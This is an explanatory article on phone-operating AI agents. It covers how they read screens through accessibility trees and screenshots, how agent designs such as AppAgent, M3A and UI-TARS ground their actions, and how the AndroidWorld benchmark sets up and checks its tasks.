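# Benchmarks for phone-operating AI agents and the effect of what the agent sees

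## How a phone agent reads a screen and acts on it

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out a request, such as adding a contact or deleting an old note, by reading a phone's screen and issuing taps, swipes and text. Papers usually call it a "mobile GUI (graphical user interface) agent". The agent uses the same screens as a person, so app developers don't need to build anything for it. To choose its actions, the agent calls a base model, which is a general language model or vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text). The rest of the agent is ordinary program code that captures the screen, writes the prompt and carries out the action the model chooses.

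A phone agent works in a loop. Its code captures the current screen and puts it into a prompt with the user's request and a record of earlier steps. The base model responds with one action. The code executes that action on the phone, waits for the screen to settle and repeats the process. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests the parts of phone agents separately, divides the usual design into parsing the screen, generating the history, inferring the action and reflecting on it. Reflection here means checking for mistakes before the action is executed, though some agents check afterwards by comparing the screens before and after. The history matters because the model's only information about earlier screens is what the code writes into the prompt.

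A phone agent chooses from a short list of actions. In *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), it can tap, long-press, swipe in four directions to scroll, type text, press enter, go back, go to the home screen, open a named app or wait. It can also return an answer if the request was a question, and declare the task complete or infeasible. The model writes its choice in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with one field for the type of action and others for the details.

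Much of this research needs no physical phone because an emulator can simulate an Android device on an ordinary computer. Android Developers' *Run apps on the Android Emulator* documents Google's version. Android Debug Bridge, or adb, is a command-line tool for communicating with a device, according to Android Developers' *Android Debug Bridge (adb)*. A command such as `adb shell input tap 955 210` makes the device respond as if a finger had touched the screen at those coordinates. Benchmarks report an agent's success rate, the percentage of tasks it completes.

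### The accessibility tree

Android keeps a structured record of what is on the screen, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind users. Each node in the tree represents an on-screen element, and the nodes nest as the elements do, so a toolbar's node contains the nodes of its buttons. According to Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeInfo*, a node can hold the element's class (button, text field, image), text, content description, hint and bounds in screen coordinates, along with flags for whether it is clickable, editable, scrollable, focused or a password field. The node also records whether the element is checked, unchecked or partly checked.

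Many of the tree's faults arise because its contents come from the app. Standard components fill in their own nodes. Compose, one of Android's toolkits for building interfaces, keeps a second tree alongside the app's description of what to draw. Android Developers' *Semantics* calls this the semantics tree, and it holds meanings without drawing instructions. For a standard switch, the tree records that it is a switch, that it is on, and that a user can click it. A component drawn by hand has no such detail until the developer adds it. The guide's example is a calendar drawn directly onto a canvas. A sighted person can tap the 17th, but the screen reader receives a single element and announces "Calendar" or, slightly better, "April Calendar".

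Icons have the same weakness, because an icon has a text description only if the developer wrote one. For a button made of an icon and the word "Like", the default tree contains only the word, according to the Android Developers testing guide. Web pages reach the tree differently, through a virtual tree that Chrome builds for the page in each tab, according to *Chrome Accessibility on Android* from Chromium, the browser's open-source project.

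A program normally reads the tree by registering as an accessibility service. Android Developers' *AccessibilityService* states that only the user can start such a service, by switching it on in the device's settings, and that developers should use one only to assist people with disabilities. Plenty of other software uses accessibility services anyway. Chromium's examples include password managers and anti-virus programs, and it estimates that roughly 7% of Android users run its accessibility code, many without realizing it. Once running, the service requests the root node of the active window and works down from there. The tree it receives may already be out of date, since the window can change at any moment. AndroidWorld gets its tree from a small forwarding app and can optionally wait for the elements to stop changing before it takes the snapshot.

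### The screenshot

A screenshot shows the screen as a grid of coloured pixels, 1,080 across and 2,400 down in AndroidWorld. It includes details that the tree tends to lose: icons, colour, photographs, and the layout that shows which label goes with which field. Some tasks require a screenshot. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent must copy expenses from an image file, expenses.jpg, into an expense tracker, and a tree does not normally contain the words inside an image.

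A screenshot's pixels don't record where an element begins and ends, or what it is. A grey rectangle with a word in it may be a button or a caption, and pale text in a field may be a hint or something the user typed. The base model has to infer this, and it can be wrong even when the evidence is visible. Rawles and colleagues describe a run in which their agent, while creating a calendar event, did not recognize that the "All-day" box was unchecked. The accessibility tree has a field for whether a box is checked, but it helps only if the agent's code passes it to the model. Screenshots are also not always available, because Android returns an error when an accessibility service tries to capture a window with secure content.

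Agents therefore fall into three types based on their input. A tree-only agent receives the accessibility tree as text, a screenshot-only agent receives the image, and a hybrid agent receives both. Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents*, propose a common tree format across operating systems. They also judge that screenshots take little engineering to support on a new platform but fill more of the model's limited context, while trees preserve roles and states better but need separate extraction code for each platform. They base these judgments on earlier literature, not their own measurements.

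### One contact form, three inputs

One of AndroidWorld's tasks reads "Create a new contact for {name}. Their number is {number}." Suppose that the name is Maria Silva, that the agent has already typed everything in, and that only the Save button remains. The form below is invented and much simplified. (The screens in MobiBench hold 36.5 elements on average.) A tree-only agent might receive it like this:

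```
0  ImageButton  "Close"        [24,150][144,270]     clickable
1  TextView     "New contact"  [180,165][640,255]
2  ImageButton  (no text)      [720,150][840,270]    clickable
3  Button       "Save"         [860,150][1050,270]   clickable
4  EditText     "Maria"        [160,620][920,770]    editable
5  EditText     "Silva"        [160,800][920,950]    editable
6  EditText     "555 0142"     [160,980][920,1130]   editable
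7  Spinner      "Mobile"       [160,1160][560,1310]  clickable
```

The bracketed pairs are the top-left and bottom-right corners of each element in pixels, and a Spinner is Android's name for a drop-down menu. The correct answer is an element index:

```
{"action_type": "click", "index": 3}
```

The list is close to ideal for this step, because the word "Save" occurs once, next to the number the model has to copy. It would work less well for other requests. Element 2 is clickable but has no label, so an agent told to mark Maria as a favourite could only guess what it does. Elements 4 and 5 have lost their captions, so the model must work out from the contents which is the surname. Android Developers' *Principles for improving app accessibility (Views)* explains how to tie a label to its field and calls for unique labels within a collection, but the agent depends on developers having followed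 this guidance. Hint text can also be mistaken for input. Before the agent typed the phone number, element 6 might well have contained the text "Phone". Android has a separate flag that marks such text as a hint, but if the agent's code drops the flag, the field looks full. Boxes can be wrong too. *Spotlight* (Li and Li, 2023) found that missing descriptions and misaligned structure were common in view hierarchies, the closely related records of how an app arranges its components.

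The plain screenshot of the same form shows a white page under a toolbar. At the left of the toolbar is a cross, then the title "New contact", then the outline of a star, and at the far right the word "Save" in blue. Below the toolbar sits a large grey circle with a camera in it, for adding a photograph, and below that the three filled fields with small captions over them. So element 2 was the favourites button. The camera was not in the list at all, because in this invented app the developer drew it by hand. A screenshot-only agent has to answer with a pixel coordinate:

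```
{"action_type": "click", "x": 955, "y": 210}
```

That point is the exact centre of the Save button, but a tap anywhere on the button works. The button measures 190 by 120 pixels, about 0.9% of the screen. The model may identify the button correctly and still give a point outside it. A tap 120 pixels left of the centre presses the star, and a tap a similar distance below the centre lands on a blank part of the page, where nothing happens and the agent may not identify the cause. Scaling can also cause misses. If the code halves the image's width and height before sending it to the model, the correct point becomes roughly (478, 105), and the code must double both coordinates before it taps.

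A marked screenshot is the same picture with numbered boxes drawn over it, 0 to 7, usually with the tree's bounds as the boxes. The agent sees a star with a 2 on it and the word "Save" with a 3, and answers with the index again:

```
{"action_type": "click", "index": 3}
```

The model can now see what the anonymous button does and does not need to estimate its position. But the camera circle has no node, so it gets no number, and an agent that can answer only with numbers cannot press it, even though it is the largest thing on the screen. The model can also misread a small digit or match it to a neighbouring element, and a label may cover part of the icon it is supposed to identify.

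### Grounding

Grounding means turning an intended action such as "tap Save" into the right element or pixel position. It is a separate skill from planning, since an agent can correctly plan to save the contact next and still tap the wrong place.

Numbered marks began as a remedy for weak grounding. In *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed that GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of that year, could describe a picture well but could hardly give accurate coordinates for a dog in it. They attributed this to a poor fit between strings of coordinates and the way a language model produces text, whereas the model can easily produce a label such as "9". Their method, Set-of-Mark, uses segmentation software to divide the image into regions and prints a label on each. Labels at the centres of regions tend to overlap, so the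 method handles the smallest regions first, removes from each larger region whatever the smaller ones already cover, and puts the label at the remaining point farthest from any edge. If a label would hide a very small region, the method moves it slightly to one side.

With marks, GPT-4V beat a specially trained model at picking out objects in photographs from a verbal description. Yang and colleagues used small samples of ordinary photographs, typically 100 per test, so the result does not show whether marks help on phone screens or with later models. They also warn against using numeric labels on images already full of numbers, which applies to a phone's dial pad.

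When the model answers with an index, it picks one of perhaps 36 listed elements, and the agent's code looks up that element's bounds and taps inside them, usually at the centre. The tap is as accurate as the bounds, but the model can only choose targets on the list. When the model answers with a coordinate, it can reach anything visible, whether or not the app reported it, but it must name a point inside the target from about 2.6 million on the 1,080 by 2,400 screen. A wrong index makes the agent tap a different control, while a wrong coordinate often narrowly misses the target.

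An index also cannot specify a position within an element. Rawles and colleagues show this with a task that requires adding text at the top of an existing note. Their agent tapped the text field as a whole, and Android put the cursor after the existing text, so the new text went at the bottom. Tapping a coordinate could have placed the cursor at the beginning. Similarly, an index can select the hand-drawn calendar but not the 17th.

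The kind of input and the kind of answer thus tend to change together. When researchers remove the tree from an agent that used it for its list of elements, they change what the agent can read and also make it work out where on the screen to tap. If the success rate then falls, the agent may be reading the screen less well or tapping less accurately, and researchers can't tell which from the success rate alone.

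## How AppAgent, M3A and screenshot-only agents are built

AppAgent and M3A, two hybrid agents that later papers often use as baselines, get a list of on-screen elements and their positions from Android, and the base model picks an element by its number. Screenshot-only agents have no such list, so they need a model that can find a position in an image. Researchers train these models on large collections of labelled screens. The agents also differ in what they keep from earlier steps and how they check their own actions, and these differences affect their success rates too.

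### AppAgent

*AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early phone agent built at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. The paper later appeared at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction. The agent first explores an app and writes notes on what the app's elements do, then consults the notes when it carries out requests. Its base model was GPT-4 with image input, and exploration does not retrain the model.

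At each step, the agent's code captures a screenshot and an XML file, a structured text listing of the interactive elements on the screen. The code identifies each element by its resource ID if the developer gave it one, and otherwise by a combination of its class, size and content. It then prints a semi-transparent number over each element on the screenshot. The identifier lets the agent find its notes on a button when the same button later appears under a different number. An identifier made from content is less dependable because it changes whenever the content does.

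The model answers with a short function call. `tap(5)` taps the element marked 5, and `swipe(21, "up", "medium")` swipes up on element 21 for one of three fixed distances. Other functions perform a one-second long press, enter text directly into a field without the on-screen keyboard, go back, and exit when the task is finished. None of these functions takes coordinates. AppAgent has no multi-touch or irregular gestures, so it cannot pinch to zoom.

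In the exploration phase, AppAgent tries to complete an assigned task in an unfamiliar app. After each action, the model compares the screenshots from before and after and writes down what the element it used appears to do. If the agent uses that element again, the model revises the note. The agent goes back when it reaches a page that has little to do with the app's main purpose, such as an advertisement. Exploration ends when the agent completes the task or reaches a step limit, which was 40 in the paper's tests. On the contact form described earlier, the agent could press the unlabelled star, see it fill in and record that it marks a favourite.

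A person can also demonstrate the app. AppAgent then records only the elements and actions the person uses, which keeps it away from irrelevant pages.

During deployment, AppAgent's prompt contains the marked screenshot, the notes for elements on the current page and an explanation of the available actions. The model describes what it observes, reasons about the next step, chooses an action and summarizes its progress. The summary goes into the next prompt as a short-term memory of the task, while the notes serve as a lasting memory of the app.

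Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 tasks for ten apps, including Gmail, Google Maps, Spotify and the image editor Lightroom. They scored 45 tasks in nine of the apps, leaving out Lightroom because it was unclear when an editing task was complete. An attempt failed if the agent had not finished within ten steps.

| Notes available | Action format | Tasks completed, of 45 | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
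| None | Raw actions | 1 | 2.2% |
| None | Numbered elements | 22 | 48.9% |
| From the agent's own exploration | Numbered elements | 33 | 73.3% |
| From watching a person | Numbered elements | 38 | 84.4% |
| Written by hand | Numbered elements | 43 | 95.6% |

The largest gain, 46.7 percentage points, came from changing the action format while the agent had no notes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the base model's difficulty producing accurate coordinates, which fits the weakness in GPT-4V that led to numbered marks. The agent's own notes added another 24.4 points.

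AppAgent completed only five more tasks with notes from watching a person than with notes from exploring. Exploration scored higher on the paper's partial-credit measure of how close the agent's final screen came to the goal (an average of 5.1, against 4.7 for demonstration). The test therefore cannot establish which source of notes is better. Zhang and colleagues also do not state whether the exploration tasks differed from the test tasks. If they overlapped, the notes would help more in this test than with new requests. Every configuration had access to the screen image, so the results do not show how AppAgent would perform without it.

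For Lightroom, the researchers gave the agent five flawed photographs and told it to fix each one "until it looks good to you". People then ranked the edits from three configurations, with 1 as the best rank. The average rank was 2.30 without notes, 1.95 with notes from a demonstration and 1.75 with handwritten notes. The agent used an average of 2.4 editing tools without notes and 5.8 with notes from a demonstration. The rankings are weak evidence of better editing because they cover only five photographs, but the tool counts show that the notes led the agent to use more of the app.

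AppAgent is a hybrid agent because it uses a screenshot marked with Android's element data. Hao, Wang and Zhou (2025) also classify it as hybrid in all three tables comparing agents in *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent*. A table that lists AppAgent as tree-only contradicts its original design.

The original AppAgent relies on the XML file to identify everything the agent may need to press. *AppAgent v2* (2024) adds text recognition and object detection to extract more details from the screenshot. These could find the contact form's hand-drawn camera button, which was missing from the tree.

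### M3A and its variants

M3A (Multimodal Autonomous Agent for Android) is the reference agent that Rawles and colleagues released with AndroidWorld. It calls the base model twice at each step, once to choose an action and once to assess the result. It does not explore apps beforehand.

Before the first call, M3A's code turns the leaf nodes of the accessibility tree (those that contain no other nodes) into a numbered list of elements. This shortens the prompt but discards the nesting that could show which elements belong together. The code then prepares two screenshots, one plain and one with a box around each element and its number in the top-left corner. The plain screenshot shows anything that a box or number might cover.

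The model receives the list, both screenshots, the user's request, the history, the available actions and guidelines for operating a phone. It responds with its reasoning and an action in JSON. On the contact form, it might reason that all the details are filled in and choose to click index 3, the Save button.

The written reasoning helps researchers diagnose failures. In one run, the model wrote that a new note already had its name, but the name field still needed to be filled in. It then typed the note's text into that field and could not recover.

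After each action, M3A calls the model again with the action, the reasoning behind it, and the element lists and marked screenshots from before and after. The model writes a short summary of what it intended, whether that worked, why it may have failed and what to do next. If the Save button had no effect, the model might recommend checking for a missing field. These summaries form the history for later steps.

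The history records the agent's progress better than what was on the screen. If a summary omits a price from a receipt, the model no longer has that price after the agent opens another app. Rawles and colleagues found that their agents struggled with tasks that depend on memory, such as copying information between apps and multiplying numbers seen earlier. M3A was also slow, averaging 3.9 minutes per task, compared with 2.5 for its text-only variant.

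That variant is T3A, which the AndroidWorld paper lists as M3A with accessibility-tree input. T3A removes the plain and marked screenshots but keeps the element list, JSON actions and summaries. Its model evaluates each action by comparing two element lists. With GPT-4 Turbo, T3A scored higher on AndroidWorld than the full M3A.

M3A-Simple removes the guidelines and the assessment after each action. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt adapted from M3A, with practical guidelines of this kind. The model should open apps with the dedicated action instead of searching the app drawer, and delete any default text before typing. The prompt also explains that scrolling "down" reveals content further down the page, although a finger would swipe up.

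In AndroidWorld tests that used the accessibility tree alone, removing these aids lowered the success rate from 30.6% to 19.8% with GPT-4 Turbo, from 19.4% to 14.7% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 9.5% to 3.4% with the smaller Gemma 2. On MobileMiniWoB++, a collection of simple web tasks adapted for Android, M3A-Simple with GPT-4 Turbo scored 67.7%, compared with 59.7% for the full version. Prompting can therefore change a score by more than ten points when the base model and the input stay the same. Because M3A-Simple removes both the guidelines and the assessments, the test does not show which mattered more.

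Rawles and colleagues also adapted SeeAct, an agent designed for websites. SeeAct selects elements from the DOM, the tree of elements that a browser builds for a web page. Android apps have no DOM, so the adapted version selects from elements in the accessibility tree. They removed the model that ranked web elements and filtered out screen elements that a user cannot operate, which left fewer than 50 candidates on most screens. They also added scrolling, long presses, the home and back buttons, and an action for opening apps.

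SeeAct has the model decide what to do from the screenshot before it sees the list of elements, so the model may commit to a target that is not on the list. In a second exchange, the model receives the candidates as lettered options, such as "B. 'Phone' icon", and chooses one or answers that none match. SeeAct's history includes its actions but not their outcomes, and the agent sometimes scrolled endlessly as a result. It completed 15.5% of AndroidWorld's tasks with GPT-4 Turbo.

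The AndroidWorld results table lists SeeAct's input as Set-of-Mark, but the printed SeeAct prompt uses lettered text options and doesn't mention marks. Input labels in results tables can therefore hide differences in how an agent presents the same information.

M3A is still used. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *AppSim-Bench* to test general models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept its observation and action format but reduced the agent to a single-model version.

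### A planner with a separate grounding model

One screenshot-only design splits each step between two models. A general model, the planner, decides what to do and describes the target in words. A smaller model trained for grounding takes the description and the screenshot and returns the target's coordinates. Gou and colleagues built UGround for this second role. Developers can change the planner without retraining UGround.

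On the contact form, the planner might output an instruction to click "the blue Save button at the top right". The code then prompts UGround for the pixel coordinates that match this description. The original UGround accepts portrait images up to 896 pixels wide, so the code must first shrink a 1,080-pixel-wide screenshot. This moves the centre of the Save button from (955, 210) to about (792, 174), so the code scales UGround's coordinates back up before it taps.

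Gou and colleagues built their AndroidWorld agent by modifying M3A. They removed the marked screenshots and the element list from both model calls and replaced actions on numbered elements with taps at coordinates. The planner still reasons about each action and summarizes its effect, but it uses plain screenshots. The agent also adds a model trained to find elements, so comparing it with M3A tests more than the change in input.

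The planner may describe the wrong element or describe the right one too vaguely (a planning error), and UGround may return the wrong point for a good description (a grounding error). Gou and colleagues sampled 60 failures from each part of three tests that used saved screens, and planning errors were the most common cause on all three. Grounding errors still caused a considerable share of failures on the mobile and desktop parts of ScreenSpot, a test of finding single elements, often because an icon had a meaning specific to one app.

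*Aria-UI* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same division with a different grounding model. Aria-UI gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, so the Save button is at roughly (884, 88) whatever the screen's resolution. One unit covers about 1 by 2.4 pixels on AndroidWorld's screen, which is precise enough for ordinary buttons.

Aria-UI can also take earlier actions as input. After the agent types into a search field, for example, the next target is likely to be the button that submits the search. The researchers trained Aria-UI to accept either a written history or one that includes earlier screenshots. On AndroidWorld, with M3A's framework and GPT-4o as the planner, adding the written history raised the success rate from 39.7% to 44.8%, or about six more tasks out of 116. M3A's own score varied by a similar amount when Rawles and colleagues changed the random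 details of the tasks, so the result suggests that history helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Aria-UI still depends on its planner for correct instructions. Yang and colleagues did not train it to correct mistaken ones, so if the planner specifies the wrong button, accurate grounding makes the agent more likely to press it.

### One model from screenshot to action

*UI-TARS* (2025) describes a single model that both plans and finds the target on the screen. The model takes the request and the screenshot, writes a short piece of reasoning called a "thought", and outputs an action such as `Click(x, y)`. Its developers started from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, and trained versions with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Besides tapping, typing and scrolling, UI-TARS has an action for requesting the user's help, for instance when an app requires a login.

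UI-TARS works from the request, all its earlier thoughts and actions, and a limited number of recent screenshots (five in the paper's experiments). The limit keeps the prompt within the model's context, since images take up much of the space. The model can check the recent screenshots again for details it didn't record in its thoughts. For older screens it has only its thoughts and actions, so it can still lose information during a long task.

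Part of UI-TARS's training covers skills that M3A gets from its prompt. UI-TARS learned to describe the difference between two consecutive screenshots and to determine whether an action had taken place, much as M3A's second call does. The training also used runs in which the model had made mistakes. Human annotators corrected the faulty step, and separately wrote a suitable next step for an agent that had already made the mistake. If the agent had closed a web page instead of bookmarking it, the next step would be to reopen the page. The training rewarded only the corrected steps. These runs came from virtual PCs, so the paper offers less direct evidence that the same training helps an agent recover on a phone.

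Most recorded demonstrations contain actions but no reasoning, so the developers had to generate the thoughts. At first they showed a vision-language model the correct action and asked for a thought leading to it, but this could produce a plausible justification unrelated to the choice. They therefore also had an early version of UI-TARS generate several thoughts and actions without seeing the correct action, and kept a thought only when its action was correct.

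GUI-Owl, first released in 2025 and updated in 2026, is another single model trained to produce coordinates from screenshots. A single model does not have to describe every target in words for a second model to interpret. However, developers cannot replace the planning component with a stronger general model and leave the rest unchanged.

### How training replaced the tree

Without the tree, an agent has to identify and locate elements from the image alone, and general models of 2023 and 2024 did this poorly. The ScreenSpot benchmark counts an answer as correct if the point falls inside the target's box. On its mobile part, GPT-4o found 20.2% of text targets and 24.9% of icons and other graphical controls. UGround found 82.8% and 60.3%, and Aria-UI found 92.3% and 73.8%.

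The training data came largely from structured records like the ones these agents no longer need. Web pages are especially useful because their code gives the exact bounding box of each element in the rendered image. Gou and colleagues used this to create 9 million examples from 773,000 web screenshots, each pairing a description with the centre of an element. The descriptions referred to elements in different ways, so a heart-shaped button might be "hollow heart button", "button below the Pokémon shirt" or "favor the Pokémon shirt".

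Web code has missing labels too, so the researchers used a vision-language model to look at the elements and supply them. Yang and colleagues did something similar for Aria-UI. Their captioning model received each element's text and position, an image of the element alone, and a wider view with the element outlined in red. A language model then turned each caption into three possible instructions. *UI-TARS* describes training on element types, bounding boxes and text that parsing tools extracted from websites, apps and operating systems. This structured data helped train the model, but the finished agent does not need it on the phone.

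These models' training on websites largely carried over to phones. When Gou and colleagues trained UGround only on their main web collection, it found 89.0% of text targets and 73.4% of graphical ones on mobile screens from descriptions written by GPT-4o. Adding the remaining data, which included about 112,000 elements from Android, raised these figures to 93.4% and 76.9%. Image resolution also affected accuracy. Aria-UI's accuracy on mobile icons and other graphical controls fell from 73.8% to 61.1% without support for high-resolution images.

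Gou and colleagues argue that agents should work from the screen as people do, because rendered screens contain the information users need while accessibility trees are often incomplete. They support the claim about accessibility trees with a survey of website home pages, which is only indirect evidence about phone apps. The claim about rendered screens is too strong, because a screenshot can leave an element's type or state unclear. Training also cannot cover every unusual icon. Gou and colleagues note that rare, app-specific symbols may require documentation or exploration, which AppAgent's notes provide.

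The table compares the designs. All of them also need a way to send taps and text to the phone.

| Agent | Input to the model | Action format | Memory | Needed from the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent | Marked screenshot and notes on elements | Element number | Notes from exploration; running summary | Screenshot and XML element file |
| M3A | Plain and marked screenshots, element list | Element number in JSON | Summary of each step | Screenshot and accessibility tree |
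| T3A | Element list | Element number in JSON | Summary of each step | Accessibility tree |
| M3A-Simple, as tested | Element list | Element number in JSON | No assessments of earlier steps | Accessibility tree |
| SeeAct, adapted | Screenshot, then lettered options | Letter and action | Earlier actions without outcomes | Screenshot and accessibility tree |
| UGround with a planner | Screenshot | Description, then coordinate | Summary of each step | Screenshot |
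| Aria-UI with a planner | Screenshot | Description, then coordinate | Planner's summaries; optional action history for grounding | Screenshot |
| UI-TARS | Current and recent screenshots | Coordinate | All thoughts and actions; last five screenshots | Screenshot |

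## How AndroidWorld sets up and scores a task

M3A and several of the other agents above have scores on AndroidWorld, a live benchmark, meaning the agent operates a running phone or emulator and its score depends on the outcome. Rawles and colleagues released it in 2024 and presented it the following year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It has 116 task templates in 20 apps. A template is a request that may have blanks, like the name and number in the contact task, which AndroidWorld's code fills in before each run. In 91 templates the agent has to do something on the phone, and in the other 25 it has to answer a question about what is already there.

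### The fixed phone and its apps

All runs in the standard setup use the same simulated phone, a Pixel 6 with Android 13. It needs only 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space, so it can run on a laptop. Because the screen size and Android version are fixed, every agent starts from the same layout, but a standard score doesn't measure how well an agent works on other phones.

The apps stay fixed too. Some, such as Settings and Contacts, come with Android and change only when Android does. The rest are open-source apps from F-Droid, an online repository, and AndroidWorld installs a fixed version of each. If an update moved a button or changed how an app stores its data, later agents would face a different test from earlier ones, and the code that checks their work might stop working. However, the fixed versions become more outdated each year as the apps people use are updated.

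AndroidWorld sets the phone's clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 at the start of each task, so "tomorrow" and "in two weeks" in a request for an event each always refer to the same date. This makes the tasks only slightly less realistic, although "today" is always the same Sunday in the middle of a month and "in two weeks" never falls in the next month.

The restriction to apps that need no login and keep their data on the device is a more serious limitation. It excludes most banking, shopping, travel and social media apps, where many people would want an agent's help and where a mistake could be expensive. But it lets AndroidWorld put an app into any chosen state and prevents companies' servers from changing the content between runs. AndroidWorld's apps also largely avoid advertisements, pop-ups and cached user data, which Im and colleagues name among the things that make live tests hard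 to repeat.

Within these limits, Rawles and colleagues chose apps from popular categories, most of them with over a million downloads. They also included some less popular apps with typical interfaces, such as Simple Calendar Pro, which works much like Google Calendar. Simple Calendar Pro, Settings, the note-taking app Markor and the recipe app Broccoli account for 59 of the 116 tasks, so an agent's overall score depends heavily on how well it handles those four apps.

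Researchers disagree about whether open-source apps make the benchmark easier or harder. Rawles and colleagues think these apps are often harder because their interfaces are less polished and have fewer shortcuts. Their agent failed to delete all the notes in Markor because it kept searching for a "delete all" button that didn't exist instead of deleting them one at a time. Im and colleagues consider the apps too simple to represent what people use. In their sample, AndroidWorld's screens averaged 28.2 elements, compared with 34.6 to 41.5 in the three other datasets they drew on. Both could be right, since having fewer elements on a screen makes each choice easier, while a missing shortcut makes the task longer. Neither group ran matching tasks in open-source and commercial apps, which would be needed to settle the question.

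### One task from start to finish

One template asks for a recurring event in Simple Calendar Pro and leaves blank the title, date, hour, repeat rule, length and description. AndroidWorld fills these in at random from a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so anyone who uses the same seed gets the same task. In one instance, the agent has to create a weekly 60-minute event titled "Review session for Budget Planning", starting on 15 October 2023 at 14:00, with a two-sentence description. H Company's *Android World Task*, a page from an AI developer, shows every step that one agent took to do this.

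For tasks like this one, which change something on the phone, AndroidWorld has a short program with separate functions for choosing the details, preparing the phone, checking the result and cleaning up. In simplified form, a run goes like this:

```
choose the task details from the seed
initialize_task()
repeat until the agent stops or reaches the step limit:
    the agent observes the screen and takes one action
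score = is_successful()
teardown()
```

The setup code resets the clock and gives the app the data it needs. The data matters most when the agent has to find something. If the task is to delete all of Thursday's events, the code writes those events directly into the calendar's database, along with "noise" events on other days that the agent must leave alone. If the task is to edit a note, the code creates that note and several irrelevant ones. Without the extra items, the agent could succeed without checking which events or note the task meant.

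In the recurring-event run, the agent opened the calendar, pressed the plus button, chose "Event" and typed the title and description. The phone's clock was set to 15:34 on 15 October, so the calendar had already selected the right date and a start time of 16:00, the next full hour. The agent tapped the start time twice to open the time picker, chose 14 on the clock face and pressed OK. It then moved the end time from 14:00 to 15:00, set the event to repeat weekly, saved it and dismissed a disclaimer. In its seventeenth step it declared the task complete, on the grounds that the event appeared on both 15 and 22 October.

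That declaration ends the run, but AndroidWorld determines the score by querying the calendar's database for an event with the requested details. The clean-up function then removes what the task left behind. The text-message task, for instance, clears the phone's message database before the agent starts and again after the check, so a message from one run can't count as a success in the next.

Random details make it harder for an agent to succeed by memorizing a sequence of taps. They can also change a task's difficulty. When the agent has to add an expense, for example, some categories are visible at once and others appear only after it scrolls sideways. Rawles and colleagues count millions of possible tasks, but these are variations on 116 templates, and about a third of the templates, such as "Take one photo", have no random details.

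Developers can therefore tune an agent to the templates even if they test it with new details. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes an agent that its developers changed over 27 rounds, using 12 seeds of AndroidWorld's tasks. They wrote the changes as general rules and tested the affected tasks with fresh seeds. Fresh seeds can show whether an agent depends on particular names and dates, but not how it would do in an app it has never seen.

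### The step limit

An agent that gets stuck could go on tapping forever, so each task has a maximum number of steps. Rawles and colleagues usually set this to about twice the number that human annotators needed. The limit is 10 for simple tasks such as turning Wi-Fi off and 120 for saving a route with several waypoints in a maps app. For the recurring event it is 28, so H Company's agent had 11 steps to spare. According to the project's documentation, Rawles and colleagues have updated the limits once, on 18 November 2024, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

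Relaxing the action limit can raise an agent's score considerably without improving the agent. In *ScopeAct*, Zhang (2026) let agents take up to 100 actions per task and then worked out which successes fell within AndroidWorld's limits, which have a median of 12. The ScopeAct agent passed the official check in 329 of 348 runs, but 47 of those successes came after the limit. Its official success rate was therefore 81.0%, compared with about 94.5% if the limit is ignored. The agent might have found shorter routes if it had run under the official limits.

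An agent that can combine several operations into one action can do more within the step limit than one with only taps and keystrokes. H Company's agent found the title field and typed into it in a single action, while an agent that must first tap the field and then type uses two steps. Zhang counts each decision by the model as one action, even if the code carries it out as several operations on the phone.

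### Three kinds of check

Through adb, AndroidWorld can read the emulator's files, app databases and system settings. Many Android apps store their data in SQLite, a common database format, so a check can often look for a new row or confirm that an old one has gone. These examples are simplified versions from the AndroidWorld paper:

| Task | Check | What the code inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Send a text message | `message_exists(phone_number, message, messaging_db)` | Message database |
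| Create a note and send its text by SMS | `(file_exists(file_name, content=text) + message_exists(phone_number, message)) / 2.0` | Note file and message database |
| Set a timer without starting it | `timer_displays(time, ui_hierarchy)` | Elements on the screen |

The text-message check passes if the database contains the right message to the right number.

The note task is a composite of two simpler tasks. Each half scores 1 or 0, and the task's score is their average, so an agent that creates the note but never sends it scores 0.5. This partial credit lets developers see incremental progress before an agent completes the whole task.

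The timer check is one of seven that inspect the screen. AndroidWorld uses these where checking the system's state would be impractical. Another is for a task that requires the agent to fill in the new-contact form without saving it. A correct agent leaves the contacts database unchanged, so the check has to inspect the form itself. The check reads the on-screen elements that Android reports, even if the agent worked only from screenshots.

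In the 25 question tasks, the agent has to give an answer but doesn't need to change anything. A typical question is which events are on the calendar for a certain date. AndroidWorld creates the relevant event and adds noise events on other dates, so that they don't change the correct answer. It then works out the correct answer from this data by counting items, adding up values or copying a field, and compares it with the agent's answer. The request specifies a format, such as a single integer or a comma-separated list of titles, so that a correct answer is less likely to fail because of its wording.

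Rawles and colleagues define question tasks in structured data files instead of separate programs, which makes new tasks easier to add. They found that a language model could draft these files, but the drafts often had missing or invented fields and vague requests, so a person had to review them. Correcting a draft could still be quicker than writing a task from scratch.

### Why AndroidWorld checks the phone's state

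AndroidWorld's database check gives the same result however the agent creates the event. In the calendar run, the agent typed the description before it set the time, and it tapped the start time twice. If a recorded demonstration set the time first and tapped it once, a strict comparison with it would count these differences as errors. Comparing final screens has a similar problem, because one agent may finish in the month view and another in the day view. AndroidWorld also has functions that send a text message directly, without using the messaging app's screens, and the database check would accept that message too.

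The checks can also be reused across apps. The same test for whether a file exists works for a file manager, a note-taking app or a media player. AndroidWorld doesn't modify the apps, whereas the scoring system in AndroidEnv, the software that connects AndroidWorld to the emulator, requires developers to change an app's source code and add logging for each task.

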